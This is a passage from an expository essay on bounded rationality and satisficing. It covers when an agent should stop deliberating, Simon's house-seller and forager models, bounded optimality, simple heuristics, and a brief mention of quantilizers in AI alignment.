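| *k* = 0.5 | 10 s | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| *k* = 5 | 0.92 s | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| *k* = 5 | 4.6 s | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

A perfect answer with no delay would be worth 1. At their best stopping times, the slower agent falls 0.33 short of this and the faster one 0.06 short. Faster thinking therefore closes most of the gap, but the faster agent still has to stop before its answer is perfect. If it thinks for as long as the slower agent should, it loses more than half of the benefit of its speed.

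The quality of the answer at the best stopping time is 1 − *c*/*k*, so it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. If the world also speeds up tenfold, perhaps because competitors bought the same computer, *c* rises to 0.5. The faster agent then stops after 0.46 seconds with an answer worth 0.90 and a net value of 0.67, exactly as before. At the original *c* of 0.05, an agent with a *k* of 0.05 or less should act on its first guess, because the first second of thought loses more value than it adds.

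*Computational Limits*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example in which the agent does best to act after about 2.5 units of time. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess. According to the textbook, quality typically improves in jumps, and an agent usually doesn't know how much it would gain by reasoning slightly longer. A performance profile helps the agent estimate that gain, but the profile is an average over past problems, and the current one may be unusual.

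The rule also depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a calculation takes six seconds and gives a perfect answer at the end but nothing before that. The first second brings no gain and reduces the net value by 0.05, so an agent that looks only one second ahead never starts. But finishing would give a net value of 0.70, slightly more than the best the slower agent in the table can do.

### Computations that could change the choice

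An agent also has to decide what to think about. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a way to put a value on each separate computation by comparing it with acting immediately. Suppose action *α* currently looks best, with an estimated value of *û_α*. A computation *S* will revise the estimates, and the agent will then take whichever action looks best. The net value of the computation is

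$$V(S)=E\Big[\max_i \hat u_i^{\,S}\Big]-\hat u_\alpha-C(|S|)$$

Here *û_i^S* is the estimate for action *i* after the computation, *E* is the average over the results the agent thinks possible, and *C*(|*S*|) is the utility lost to the time the computation takes. If *α* has the highest estimate whatever the result, the first two terms are equal and the computation has negative value.

The coffee robot can use this formula at the junction. At an ordinary moment, going left is worth 65 points on average (80 if clear, 20 if crowded) and going right is worth 60. Suppose the robot could predict the crowd perfectly from the day's records. Three times in four it would go left and get 80, and once in four it would go right and get 60, for an average of 75. The prediction therefore adds ten points on average. The robot loses one point for each second it spends, so it should make the prediction only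 if that takes less than ten seconds.

Suppose instead that the right corridor is so long that turning right is worth only 10. The robot is as uncertain about the crowd as before, but left is now better even when it is crowded, so predicting the crowd has no value. An agent can infer very little about how long to think from how uncertain it is, unless it also knows which mistakes that uncertainty could cause.

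#### Looking one step ahead

The value of a computation can depend on the computations that could follow it, and there are far too many possible sequences to consider. Estimating their value would also take time, and the agent would then have to decide how much time to spend estimating. Russell and Wefald therefore used the *single-step assumption*, which treats each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts. The agent performs the computation with the highest net value, repeats this until no computation has a positive net value, and then acts.

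This fails when computations are useful only in combination. Suppose a shortcut has two doors, each equally likely to be locked or unlocked. The shortcut takes 10 seconds if both are unlocked. Otherwise the robot has to turn back and arrives after 90 seconds. The shortcut's value is therefore 90 or 10, averaging 30, while the ordinary route is worth 60. The robot can spend two seconds per door working out from the security schedule whether it is locked.

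If the robot finds that one door is unlocked, the value of the shortcut rises only to 50, and the robot still takes the ordinary route. Neither calculation alone can change the choice, so a robot that looks only one step ahead does neither. But one time in four both doors are unlocked and the robot gains 30 points by doing both calculations, which averages 7.5 points. The calculations take only three seconds on average, equivalent to three points, because the robot can skip the second door if the first is locked. The robot that looks only one step ahead therefore loses an average of 4.5 points by not starting.

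Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule may stop too early, but never keeps computing when the ideal policy would stop.

On average, the utility an ideal agent gives up by computing is no more than perfect information would be worth, though in a single case it may be more. Suppose a success is worth 1 unit of utility. One option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. Knowing the second option's rate would be worth 1/12, or about 0.083. If each simulated run of that option uses up 0.005, the agent should keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 runs on average.

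The first two runs cancel out four times in nine. The agent then knows only what it knew at the start, and it can't recover what it has spent, so it should continue for the same reason it started. This ideal agent spends more than 0.083 on thinking in about one in 660 decisions. An agent that thought for longer than the decision was worth may therefore not have made a mistake.

#### Othello

Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the single-step assumption fails in general, but it worked well in the board game Othello. Their program, which they describe in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), beat alpha-beta, a standard search method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that can't affect the result. Russell and Wefald's program instead examined the positions most likely to improve its choice of move, and stopped when none seemed worth the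 time.

Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) improved the program by letting it examine one reply at a time. The new version won six of eight games against an alpha-beta search that looked six moves ahead and judged positions the same way. It examined about 76,000 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program was the stronger player, but a sixtyfold difference in positions examined is hard to dismiss. The count leaves out the work of estimating which positions were worth examining, though.

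### Deadlines, steady costs and vanishing chances

The examples so far mostly assume that each second of delay loses a fixed amount of value, but delay can matter in other ways. If the agent from the table has a hard deadline in ten seconds and loses nothing by waiting until then, it should think for all ten, minus the time it needs to act, because even the last few seconds improve the answer very slightly. With a deadline in three seconds, it has to settle for an answer worth 0.78.

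Farquhar, following Horvitz, also considers combinations of the two. With both a deadline and a steady penalty for delay, the agent should stop thinking at the deadline or after 4.6 seconds, whichever comes first. If delay carries no penalty for a while and then a penalty of 0.05 per second, the agent should stop when the penalty-free period ends or after 4.6 seconds, whichever comes later.

An opportunity may also vanish at an unknown moment, as when a lift door is about to close. Suppose that in each second there is a chance of about *h* that it disappears, however long it has already lasted. The expected value of acting at time *t* is then e^(−*ht*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)), and the best stopping time is

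$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{k}{h}\right)$$

With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.05, the agent should stop thinking after 4.8 seconds. Its answer is then worth 0.91 and the opportunity is still there 79% of the time, so the expected value is 0.72. The opportunity lasts 20 seconds on average, but the agent would do much worse if it treated that average as a deadline. After 20 seconds, its answer would be almost perfect, but the opportunity would still be open only 37% of the time.

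When the opportunity might vanish, the agent should stop thinking after 4.8 seconds, close to the 4.6 seconds for a steady penalty on delay. Higher stakes justify longer thinking only in the case of the steady penalty. If a good answer becomes ten times as valuable while the penalty stays at 0.05 per second, the agent should think for 9.2 seconds. If the opportunity might vanish, it should still stop after 4.8 seconds, because higher stakes increase the value of a better answer and the loss from missing the opportunity in the same proportion.

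#### A patient in intensive care

Eric Horvitz applied this reasoning to medicine in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). An automated system monitoring a patient whose breathing is getting worse has to decide whether to give a costly treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The system can estimate this probability by running many random simulations of a medical model. The estimate gets more precise with time, but the patient is gasping for breath, so Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes.

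The system also has a simplified model that improves faster at first but levels off sooner, and a stored default that is available at once and never improves. Horvitz drew the curves by hand, without patient data, to show their general shape. Some invented numbers show how the choice changes. Suppose the full simulation gives an answer worth 1 − e^(−0.2*t*) after *t* minutes, the simplified model gives 0.7(1 − e^(−2*t*)), and the default is worth 0.4. Each entry below is the most a method can achieve if the system stops it at the best moment.

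| Time in which delay halves the value of an answer | Full simulation | Simplified model | Stored default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 minutes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 21 seconds | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The full simulation is best while the patient is fairly stable. If oxygen levels become critical, the system should switch to the simplified model, and if blood pressure suddenly collapses, it should use the default without calculating anything. Urgency therefore affects both which method an agent should use and how long to run it. A doctor who follows a memorised protocol in an emergency may be making the best decision available, even if an hour's analysis would have found a better treatment.

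Horvitz later built a system called Protos that monitored the progress of its own calculations to find the best time to stop and act. In his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, he reports that it can be worth using some of the scarce computing time to decide how best to solve the problem.

### Reasoning models that think too much or too little

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer also have to stop at some point. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. On easy puzzles the models often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. Versions that answered without long reasoning did as well or better on these puzzles.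 As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models reasoned for longer, up to a point. Beyond that point their accuracy collapsed and they reasoned less, even though they were well short of their length limits.

These models date from early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. Their overlong reasoning on easy puzzles was clearly wasteful, but reasoning less about the hardest ones may sometimes have been sensible. An agent should give up early on a puzzle it can't solve with the time and computation it has, and some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution at all. This doesn't justify reasoning less about the Tower of Hanoi, which a short, well-known procedure always solves. With ten disks it takes 1,023 moves, and a list of that length should have fitted within the limits.

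The easy puzzles also raise a problem for the theory. Farquhar shows that if an agent revises its estimates consistently, extra computation without a penalty can never make its choice worse on average. This guarantee doesn't cover a model that can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one as it reasons, so such a model may need to stop early even when there is no penalty for taking longer.

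## Whether settling for good enough is optimising with the costs counted

An agent that follows the stopping rules for deliberation weighs the gain from more thought against the loss from delay, so it is still optimising. Satisficing looks different because an agent following Simon's rule considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, without estimating what further search would bring.

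Simon's example is somebody selling a house. Offers arrive in sequence, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. A seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer above that. If several offers arrive together, the seller takes the highest. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but a seller offered $16,000 doesn't have a $25,000 offer to compare it with.

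Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A landlord who lets a flat within an hour will probably ask for more next time, and one who waits two months will ask for less. An agent can also respond to failure by looking for new kinds of option, and Simon thought that more persistent organisms rely more on this and less on lowering their standards.

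Satisficing also works when an agent has several aims and no common scale for comparing them. Someone choosing a job may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is. To optimise, they would have to decide how many dollars make up for a wet winter. A satisficer needs only a minimum for each aim, and takes the first job that meets them all.

### What another look is worth

Many economists would say that all of this is still optimising. If searching uses time or other resources, an optimiser also stops before seeing every option, and the aspiration level is just the answer to an optimisation problem.

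In some cases this is exactly right. Suppose each offer for the house is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each look at a new offer costs 0.02, and the seller can't return to an offer after refusing it. With an aspiration level of *r*, the next offer beats *r* with probability 1 − *r*, and beats it by (1 − *r*)/2 on average when it does. A seller holding an offer of exactly *r* therefore gains (1 − *r*)²/2 on average from one more look. The best level is the one at which this gain equals the cost *c* of the look:

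$$\frac{(1-r)^2}{2}=c\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=1-\sqrt{2c}$$

When *c* is 0.02, the best level is 0.8. One offer in five reaches it, so the seller looks at five offers on average. The table compares this level with others.

| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average price accepted | Cost of looking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
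| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

A seller who holds out for 0.99 gets a very high price but spends, on average, twice that amount on the search. A seller who accepts the first offer of at least 0.8 follows Simon's rule exactly, and no other rule has a better expected result.

A falling aspiration level can be optimal too. Suppose looking is free but the seller must sell within five days, with one offer a day. On the last day the seller has to take that day's offer, which is worth 0.5 on average, so on the fourth day the seller should refuse anything below 0.5. Working backwards gives levels of 0.63 on the third day, 0.70 on the second and 0.74 on the first. In an appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon himself derived the general rule that each day's acceptance price should equal the price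 the seller can expect by refusing and continuing to choose well.

### A seller who doesn't know the market

Simon replied that sellers rarely have the information this calculation needs. A seller can follow an acceptance price without knowing anything about the market, but needs nearly complete knowledge of later offers to work out the best one. He thought that a seller without this knowledge would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust it.

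Suppose offers range from 0 to 0.75, but the seller believes they go up to 1. A seller who calculates a level of 0.8 and keeps to it will never sell, and will go on paying for looks indefinitely. A seller who starts at 0.8 and lowers the level by 0.05 after each refusal nets about 0.51. Someone who knew the true range would set a level of 0.58 and net 0.58. If the market is as good as the seller believed, the falling level nets 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the best fixed level. Lowering the level therefore keeps a mistaken seller from paying for looks forever, and loses very little if the seller's beliefs are right.

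An optimiser could instead treat the range of offers as unknown and revise its beliefs after each offer. But its acceptance level would then depend on every offer so far, and the calculation would take much longer.

The calculation itself may not be worth doing. A seller who guesses a level of 0.7 nets 0.783, so finding the best level would add only 0.017. If the calculation costs as much as one look, the seller should skip it. But the seller can't know how small the gain is without doing the calculation or estimating its result. Estimating also takes time, so the seller would have to decide whether the estimate was worth making. Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption was a way to avoid the same regress.

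Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, notes that many philosophers have drawn a drastic conclusion from this regress: anyone who takes seriously the time and resources that deliberation takes must give up optimising altogether. A milder conclusion seems more reasonable for the house seller, who can set the threshold by a rough guess because any level from 0.6 to 0.9 achieves at least 94% of the best result. In this example, then, setting a suitable threshold is not as difficult as optimising, a worry reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The guess should probably be low, because taking the first offer is far less harmful than holding out for 0.99.

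Bad guesses do more harm in some other problems, and we still need to explain why it is rational for the seller to guess. There are three proposed explanations.

### Moving the optimising to a designer

In I. J. Good's Type 2 rationality, the agent itself does the optimising. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as choosing among all the combinations of thinking and acting available to the agent for one decision. In chess with a time limit, a Type 2 player would examine the sequence of positions that leads to the best move, out of all the sequences it could finish in time. Good suggested a fairly simple procedure for chess, but Russell and Subramanian point out that it is far from optimal. Finding the best sequence also takes computation, so Type 2 rationality does not remove the regress.

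Engineers usually stop the regress by making the last step take very little computation. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, argue that because reasoning about reasoning is supposed to save computation, it must be highly efficient. They recommend policies that run in effectively constant time, either learned by the robot or worked out beforehand by engineers. The robot then decides how much to think by habit, without deliberating about the habit. This stops the regress, but leaves open whether the habit is a good one.

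Bounded optimality provides a standard for judging it. For a machine *M* and a set of environments **E**, Russell and Subramanian define the best program as

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\underset{l\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where 𝓛_M is the set of programs the machine can run, and *V* is the average value of what happens when it runs program *l*. Since *V* depends on what happens in the world, it already includes the effects of any delay.

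#### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked this out for a machine that reads postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The machine has several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. Letters arrive at irregular intervals. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the best answer it has so far, or reject the current letter if it has none.

The best choice of network depends on when the next letter arrives. Suppose a fast network takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes four seconds and is right 95% of the time. If the next letter always arrives after ten seconds, the machine should run only the slow network. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in those ten seconds, the slow network alone sorts 57% of letters correctly, because it often fails to finish, and the fast network alone sorts 54%. Running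 the fast one and then the slow one sorts 71.5%, since the machine nearly always has some answer ready.

In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, the designer could choose from 40 networks. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew when the arrival times became more irregular.

An algorithm chose the sequence before the machine started work, so the machine never has to compute how long to think, and there is no regress at the moment of choice. The designer must know how accurate the networks are, how long they take and how often letters arrive, but moderate errors do little harm. Russell and Subramanian proved that if every learned network is within *ε* of the best one with the same running time, and every estimate of a network's quality is within *ε_q* of the truth, the resulting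 program falls short of the best by at most *ε* + 2*ε_q*. If both errors are one percentage point, the program falls short by at most three.

The best program is harder to find for a more difficult task, such as tournament chess. The number of different programs that fit in eight megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits. At least one of them must be the best at chess, but Russell and Subramanian cannot yet say which. The designer also has limited time and resources, so for tasks like chess the regress has moved from the machine to the designer.

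Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match every rival when given a machine faster by some fixed factor. For the mail sorter, one program meets this standard under any kind of time pressure. It runs networks with longer and longer time limits, and needs a machine about four times as fast as its rivals'. But if each second carries a fixed penalty, this program can't determine when to stop. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving it an aspiration level, equal to the quality that the best program for that penalty would reach. The program satisfices by stopping at that level, but somebody else has to find the level by optimising.

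#### Optimal from the outside

Icard generalises this division of labour. He scores a program *π* by how well it performs minus what it costs to run:

$$\mathcal{V}(\pi)=\mathcal{U}(\pi)-\mathcal{C}(\pi)$$

An agent is *resource rational* to the extent that its program has a high score. Icard answers the regress by saying that this assessment is made from outside, so the agent need not know the equation or try to maximise anything. The house seller who guesses 0.7 without calculating scores 0.783, while one who spends 0.02 on calculating the best level scores 0.78. Guessing is therefore the better program, even if the seller could never show it.

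Satisficing is a special case of this scheme. If a theorist treats every program that guarantees a certain level as equally good, all of them are optimal. William Baumol and Richard Quandt joked in 1964, in a footnote that Icard quotes, that satisficing is maximisation "with only constraints and no maximization".

This may make it too easy to defend the claim that satisficing is really optimising. In the house example, every aspiration level is optimal for some cost of looking. A seller who settles for 0.6 is optimising if each look costs 0.08, and one who holds out for 0.9 is optimising if each look costs 0.005. If nobody has measured the cost, the claim can't be wrong. Icard guards against this by requiring the same rate for converting time or energy into value for all the programs being compared. By a similar test, a seller who settled for 0.6 on one house and held out for 0.9 on the next,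 in the same market and with the same cost of looking, could not have been optimising both times.

The outside view is also limited in what it can explain. Icard cites work by Iris van Rooij, Patricia Rich and colleagues, who argue that finding the best program is often as hard as the task itself, and that evolution faces the same obstacle. If so, there is little reason to expect people or animals to have the best program for a complicated task, and theorists often can't find it either.

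The outside view rules out the kind of satisficing in which an agent chooses a worse option when a better one is already available. This is different from choosing not to search for the best option. A seller who has offers of 0.85 and 0.95 has no reason to take 0.85 merely because it is good enough. Simon's seller avoids this mistake by taking the highest offer of the day.

### Plans that have no best one

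Bounded optimality and resource rationality both assume that a best program exists, even if nobody can find it. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues against the corresponding assumption that a best plan exists. His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices.

Suppose a robot can make a delivery to office 1, which is worth 10, or to office 2, which is worth 8. If recharging its battery is worth 5, delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, which is more than just delivering to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but a plan to deliver to office 2, recharge and run a further errand could be worth more than that. Since a plan can nearly always be extended, nearly every plan has a better alternative. A robot that adopted a plan only if no alternative had a higher expected value would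 never adopt one.

The robot may need to consider recharging and the delivery together even though they are unrelated. Pollock illustrates this with a truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both at once, but this may damage the springs, so two trips are better. The two trips serve unrelated goals, and the agent can see that they are the best choice only if it considers them together.

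Plans for the whole of an agent's life can't be extended, so they can be ranked. Pollock objects that no realistic agent could construct one. If an agent distinguishes situations by just 300 yes-or-no features, its plan has to cover 2^300 situations. That is about 10^90, more than the estimated number of particles in the universe.

These are two separate arguments, and the second is weaker than it looks. If an agent has a finite life and a finite number of possible actions and observations, a best plan for its whole life exists, though there is no best partial plan. And an agent can sometimes find the best plan without considering every situation, as another of Pollock's own examples shows. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each block removed earns $100, and each press costs $2. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm picks up a greasy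 block only one time in ten. The player has 300 turns and may pay a dollar between turns to look at the table. The problem has about 10^180 possible states, but everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press every button once and never look.

#### Improving the plan one change at a time

Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent's master plan, *M*, combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It should make a change *C* to the master plan if the change raises the plan's expected value:

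$$EV(M\,\Delta\,C)>EV(M)$$

where *M* Δ *C* is the master plan after the change. A change may remove plans as well as add them. If a robot truck finds a cheaper petrol station, adding a second refuelling stop would be pointless, so it has to drop the first one. The value of a change also depends on the rest of the plan. Recharging the battery is worth much less if the robot already intends to replace it.

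Pollock distinguishes his account of planning from satisficing in two ways. A satisficer rejects a plan that falls below its threshold, while Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing. A satisficer is also content once it has a satisfactory plan, while Pollock's agent switches if it later finds a better one. The second difference matters only for decisions the agent can still reverse, and Simon's seller can't switch to a better offer after selling the house.

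Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, describes decision-making as a process that never terminates and has no precise target. On this account, the agent doesn't need to decide when to stop planning, and when it has to act, it uses the best plan it has found so far. This works if the deadline is external, as when a bank closes at four. But if every second of delay loses a little value, the agent has to choose when to act, so it needs a stopping rule.

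The rule is also more permissive than it needs to be. It allows an agent that has thought of two incompatible changes, worth 3 and 9, to adopt the one worth 3 because it is an improvement. The agent would do better to compare the changes it has already thought of and adopt the best. This would be optimising over a short list, which Pollock's argument does not rule out.

### Simple rules when the estimates are poor

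The argument against optimising so far has been that it takes too much time or information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives another, which would apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. He and his colleagues argue that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones, an effect they call "less is more". If an agent's description of a problem contains errors, the best answer to the problem as described may be a poor answer to the real one.

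Investing shows how this happens. Suppose two funds have independent yearly returns that typically vary by 20 percentage points. One will earn an average of 6% a year above the safe rate and the other 4%, but the investor has to work out which is better from ten years of data. Ten-year averages are so noisy that the worse fund comes out ahead about 41% of the time, and reducing this to 5% would take about 540 years of data. Even if the investor knew the true averages, the ideal split of 60% in the better fund and 40% in the other would improve the ratio of return to risk by only 2% over an equal split. An optimiser that trusts the ten-year averages may put nearly everything in the worse fund while pursuing this very small gain.

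Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested this on real data in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They compared 14 models for choosing investments with the rule of dividing the money equally among all available assets. Across seven datasets, no model consistently beat equal division on returns it hadn't used for its estimates. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50.

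Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the inputs were at fault. The models had used average returns over the last five or ten years as forecasts, which no sensible investor would do. With longer records, or even simple but plausible assumptions about returns, their optimised portfolios did better than equal division. In 2011 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou found that mixing equal division with an optimised portfolio usually did better than equal division alone.

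The replies don't refute Gigerenzer's point for an agent that has only poor estimates and treats them as facts. But they suggest that the remedy is often to allow for errors in the estimates, which can itself be a form of optimising. In Icard's terms, equal division is a program that scores higher than a more elaborate one. It isn't an example of satisficing, because it has no aspiration level and involves no search. The portfolio studies therefore support simple rules, but they don't show that an agent should stop at the first acceptable option.

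Errors in the goal can do similar damage to errors in the estimates. This gives people who write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, a separate reason to favour satisficing. If a system's goal leaves out something people care about, the highest-scoring action may sacrifice it. Stopping at a moderate score reduces the need for such an action but doesn't guarantee safety, since the first action to reach that score might be harmful. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a variant, the quantilizer, which chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions a trusted person might take. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it would be if the system imitated that person.

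### When good enough is as hard as best

Satisficing can also fail to save work. Simon compared it with linear programming, a method for allocating resources under fixed limits, where checking whether some plan stays within the limits is a separate problem from finding the best such plan. He proposed treating a minimum payoff as one more limit, so that the planner could stop at the first plan that met them all.

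But deciding whether any plan reaches a certain level can be about as hard as finding the best plan. Suppose a courier's shortest tour takes a whole number of minutes between 1 and 1,024. The courier can ask whether any tour takes 512 minutes or less, use the answer to halve the range, and repeat. Ten answers reveal the length of the shortest tour, so if such questions were easy at every level, finding the optimum would be easy too. Littman's theorem about compactly described planning problems is about a question of this kind, namely whether any plan reaches the goal with a given probability.

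A loose enough level does save work. If the direct route between two offices is never longer than a detour, a quick method always finds a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. The boundary between easy and hard levels is sometimes sharp. In a 3-SAT formula where every clause has three different variables, setting each variable by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three tosses go against it. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be true at once. An agent content with an average of 87.5% can therefore toss coins, but unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method will always achieve 88%.

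The agent usually doesn't know where this boundary lies, so it helps if the level can move. If the level falls whenever the search goes badly, the agent will eventually accept something without having to establish whether any option reached the original level. But it loses any guarantee about the quality of what it accepts. That is fine for a house price, but not for a bridge that has to carry a certain load or a robot that must not run into people.

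When an agent can't lower its standard, it can still look for options outside the original set, as Simon expected persistent organisms to do. He once gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the probability. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

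## How the body and the surroundings simplify the choice

In his 1955 paper, Simon dealt mainly with the limits of the chooser and promised a sequel about the environment. That sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), describes an organism that can live quite safely without comparing any options, provided its surroundings are of the right kind.

### An organism that only has to eat

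The organism needs only food. It lives on a nearly bare surface dotted with small heaps of food, and can see only a short way in each direction. Miłkowski (2017) summarises its rule in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*. The organism explores at random until it sees food, then goes to it and eats. It can rest if a meal supplies more energy than it uses in finding and reaching the next one.

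In Simon's model, an organism's chance of survival depends on four quantities. The organism searches for food on a surface that Simon treats as a network of branching paths. A fraction *p* of the branch points have food, and *d* paths lead on from each point. The organism can see *v* moves ahead, and its reserves last for *H* moves after a meal.

Each move brings *d^v* new points into view at the edge of its sight. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *d^v* times. Once the organism sees food, it needs *v* moves to get there, so it has to see some within the first *H* − *v* moves. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

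$$P_{\text{starve}}=(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}$$

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and a meal lasts 100 moves. The table shows how much depends on sight.

| Moves ahead it can see | New points in view per move | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 2 | 100 | 38% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.006% |

A blind organism would almost certainly die, while one that sees three moves ahead and has reserves for 100 moves has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of starving before each meal. Because the risk returns after every meal, its chance of getting through 1,000 meals is 94%. Storage capacity matters too. With reserves for 50 moves, the risk per meal is only 0.9%, but the organism's chance of getting through 1,000 meals falls to roughly 1 in 10,000.

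The organism doesn't need a utility function. Any heap of food will keep it alive, so it never has to work out how much better one heap is than another. Adding a second need changes little. If water is scattered independently of food, the same random search finds both, and a very simple priority rule is enough to stop the organism dying of thirst while it eats.

### Where the same rule starves

Settings in which the rule fails are easy to find. If food is ten times rarer, an organism that can see three moves ahead has a 38% chance of starving before its next meal. If instead only two paths lead on from each point, rather than ten, the chance is 93%. The risk is also 38% if the total amount of food stays the same but the heaps always appear in groups of ten, because the organism then has a tenth as many independent chances to see food.

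The calculation also assumes that every move reveals new ground. An organism that picks each step at random on a square grid often retraces its path, visiting only about 50 different squares in 100 steps. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the 1956 model, shows that fairly direct movement makes the search more efficient and that vision matters when food is rare.

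*The Advantage of Foraging Myopically* (2018) models a forager that walks at random on an endless grid where food never grows back. The forager eats whatever it lands on and starves if it goes a fixed number of steps without a meal. It must starve eventually, because it clears the food from a growing area around itself. A forager that sometimes fails to notice the food it lands on can live much longer. A meal only restores its reserves to full, so food eaten on a nearly full stomach is mostly wasted, while food left behind may save it later.

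Memory can help where random search is too dangerous. *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* studies a forager that has found one patch of food and remembers the way back. With reserves for 100 moves, it can explore up to 50 moves away and still return safely. But it has to decide how far out to go, because each move further out leaves fewer moves for searching before it must turn back.

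### The ant and the beach

Simon's best-known example of help from the surroundings is an ant walking home across a beach. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he describes how it angles up a small dune and detours around a pebble. Most of the complexity in its path comes from the beach, because the ant just deals with obstacles as it reaches them. This can easily lead it into long detours that an animal able to see further would avoid.

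People can also arrange an environment so that a simple rule works. Somebody who wants the cheapest phone with at least 256 gigabytes of storage would normally have to look at every phone and remember the cheapest suitable one so far. If the shop's website filters by storage and sorts by price, the shop's computer makes those comparisons instead. The shopper can take the first phone on the list and still get the best one, not merely one that is good enough. *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures* (2018) models this kind of help formally and shows that a rich enough environment lets a simpler procedure achieve a complex goal.

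The surroundings don't explain everything about how people reason. Simon and his long-time collaborator Allen Newell gave people puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. People approached the same puzzle in very different ways. Miłkowski points out that the task can't explain these differences, because it was the same for everyone.

### What a body does without calculating

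A fielder could try to calculate where a high ball will land from the wind and the ball's speed, direction and spin. Gerd Gigerenzer describes a much easier method, the *gaze heuristic*. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder looks at it, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant.

The geometry is simple if the ball is coming straight towards the fielder. Let *h* be its height above eye level and *x* its horizontal distance from the fielder. The gaze angle *θ* then satisfies

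$$\tan\theta=\frac{h}{x}\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

If the fielder keeps the angle of gaze *θ* constant, the horizontal distance to the ball, *x*, shrinks in proportion to the ball's height above eye level, *h*. At 45 degrees, the ball is 20 metres away when it is 20 metres up, and 5 metres away when it is 5 metres up. When it comes down to eye level, the distance is zero and the fielder is in the right place, without having known beforehand where that would be. If a gust slows the ball, the angle starts to change and the fielder corrects it by changing speed, so there is no need to estimate the wind.

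The rule fails while the ball is still rising, since keeping the angle constant would mean backing away from the ball. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out that, without air resistance, the tangent of the angle increases at a constant rate throughout the flight if the fielder runs at exactly the right steady speed. The fielder can therefore speed up or slow down to keep that rate constant. Neither method helps if the ball will land too far away for the fielder to reach in time.

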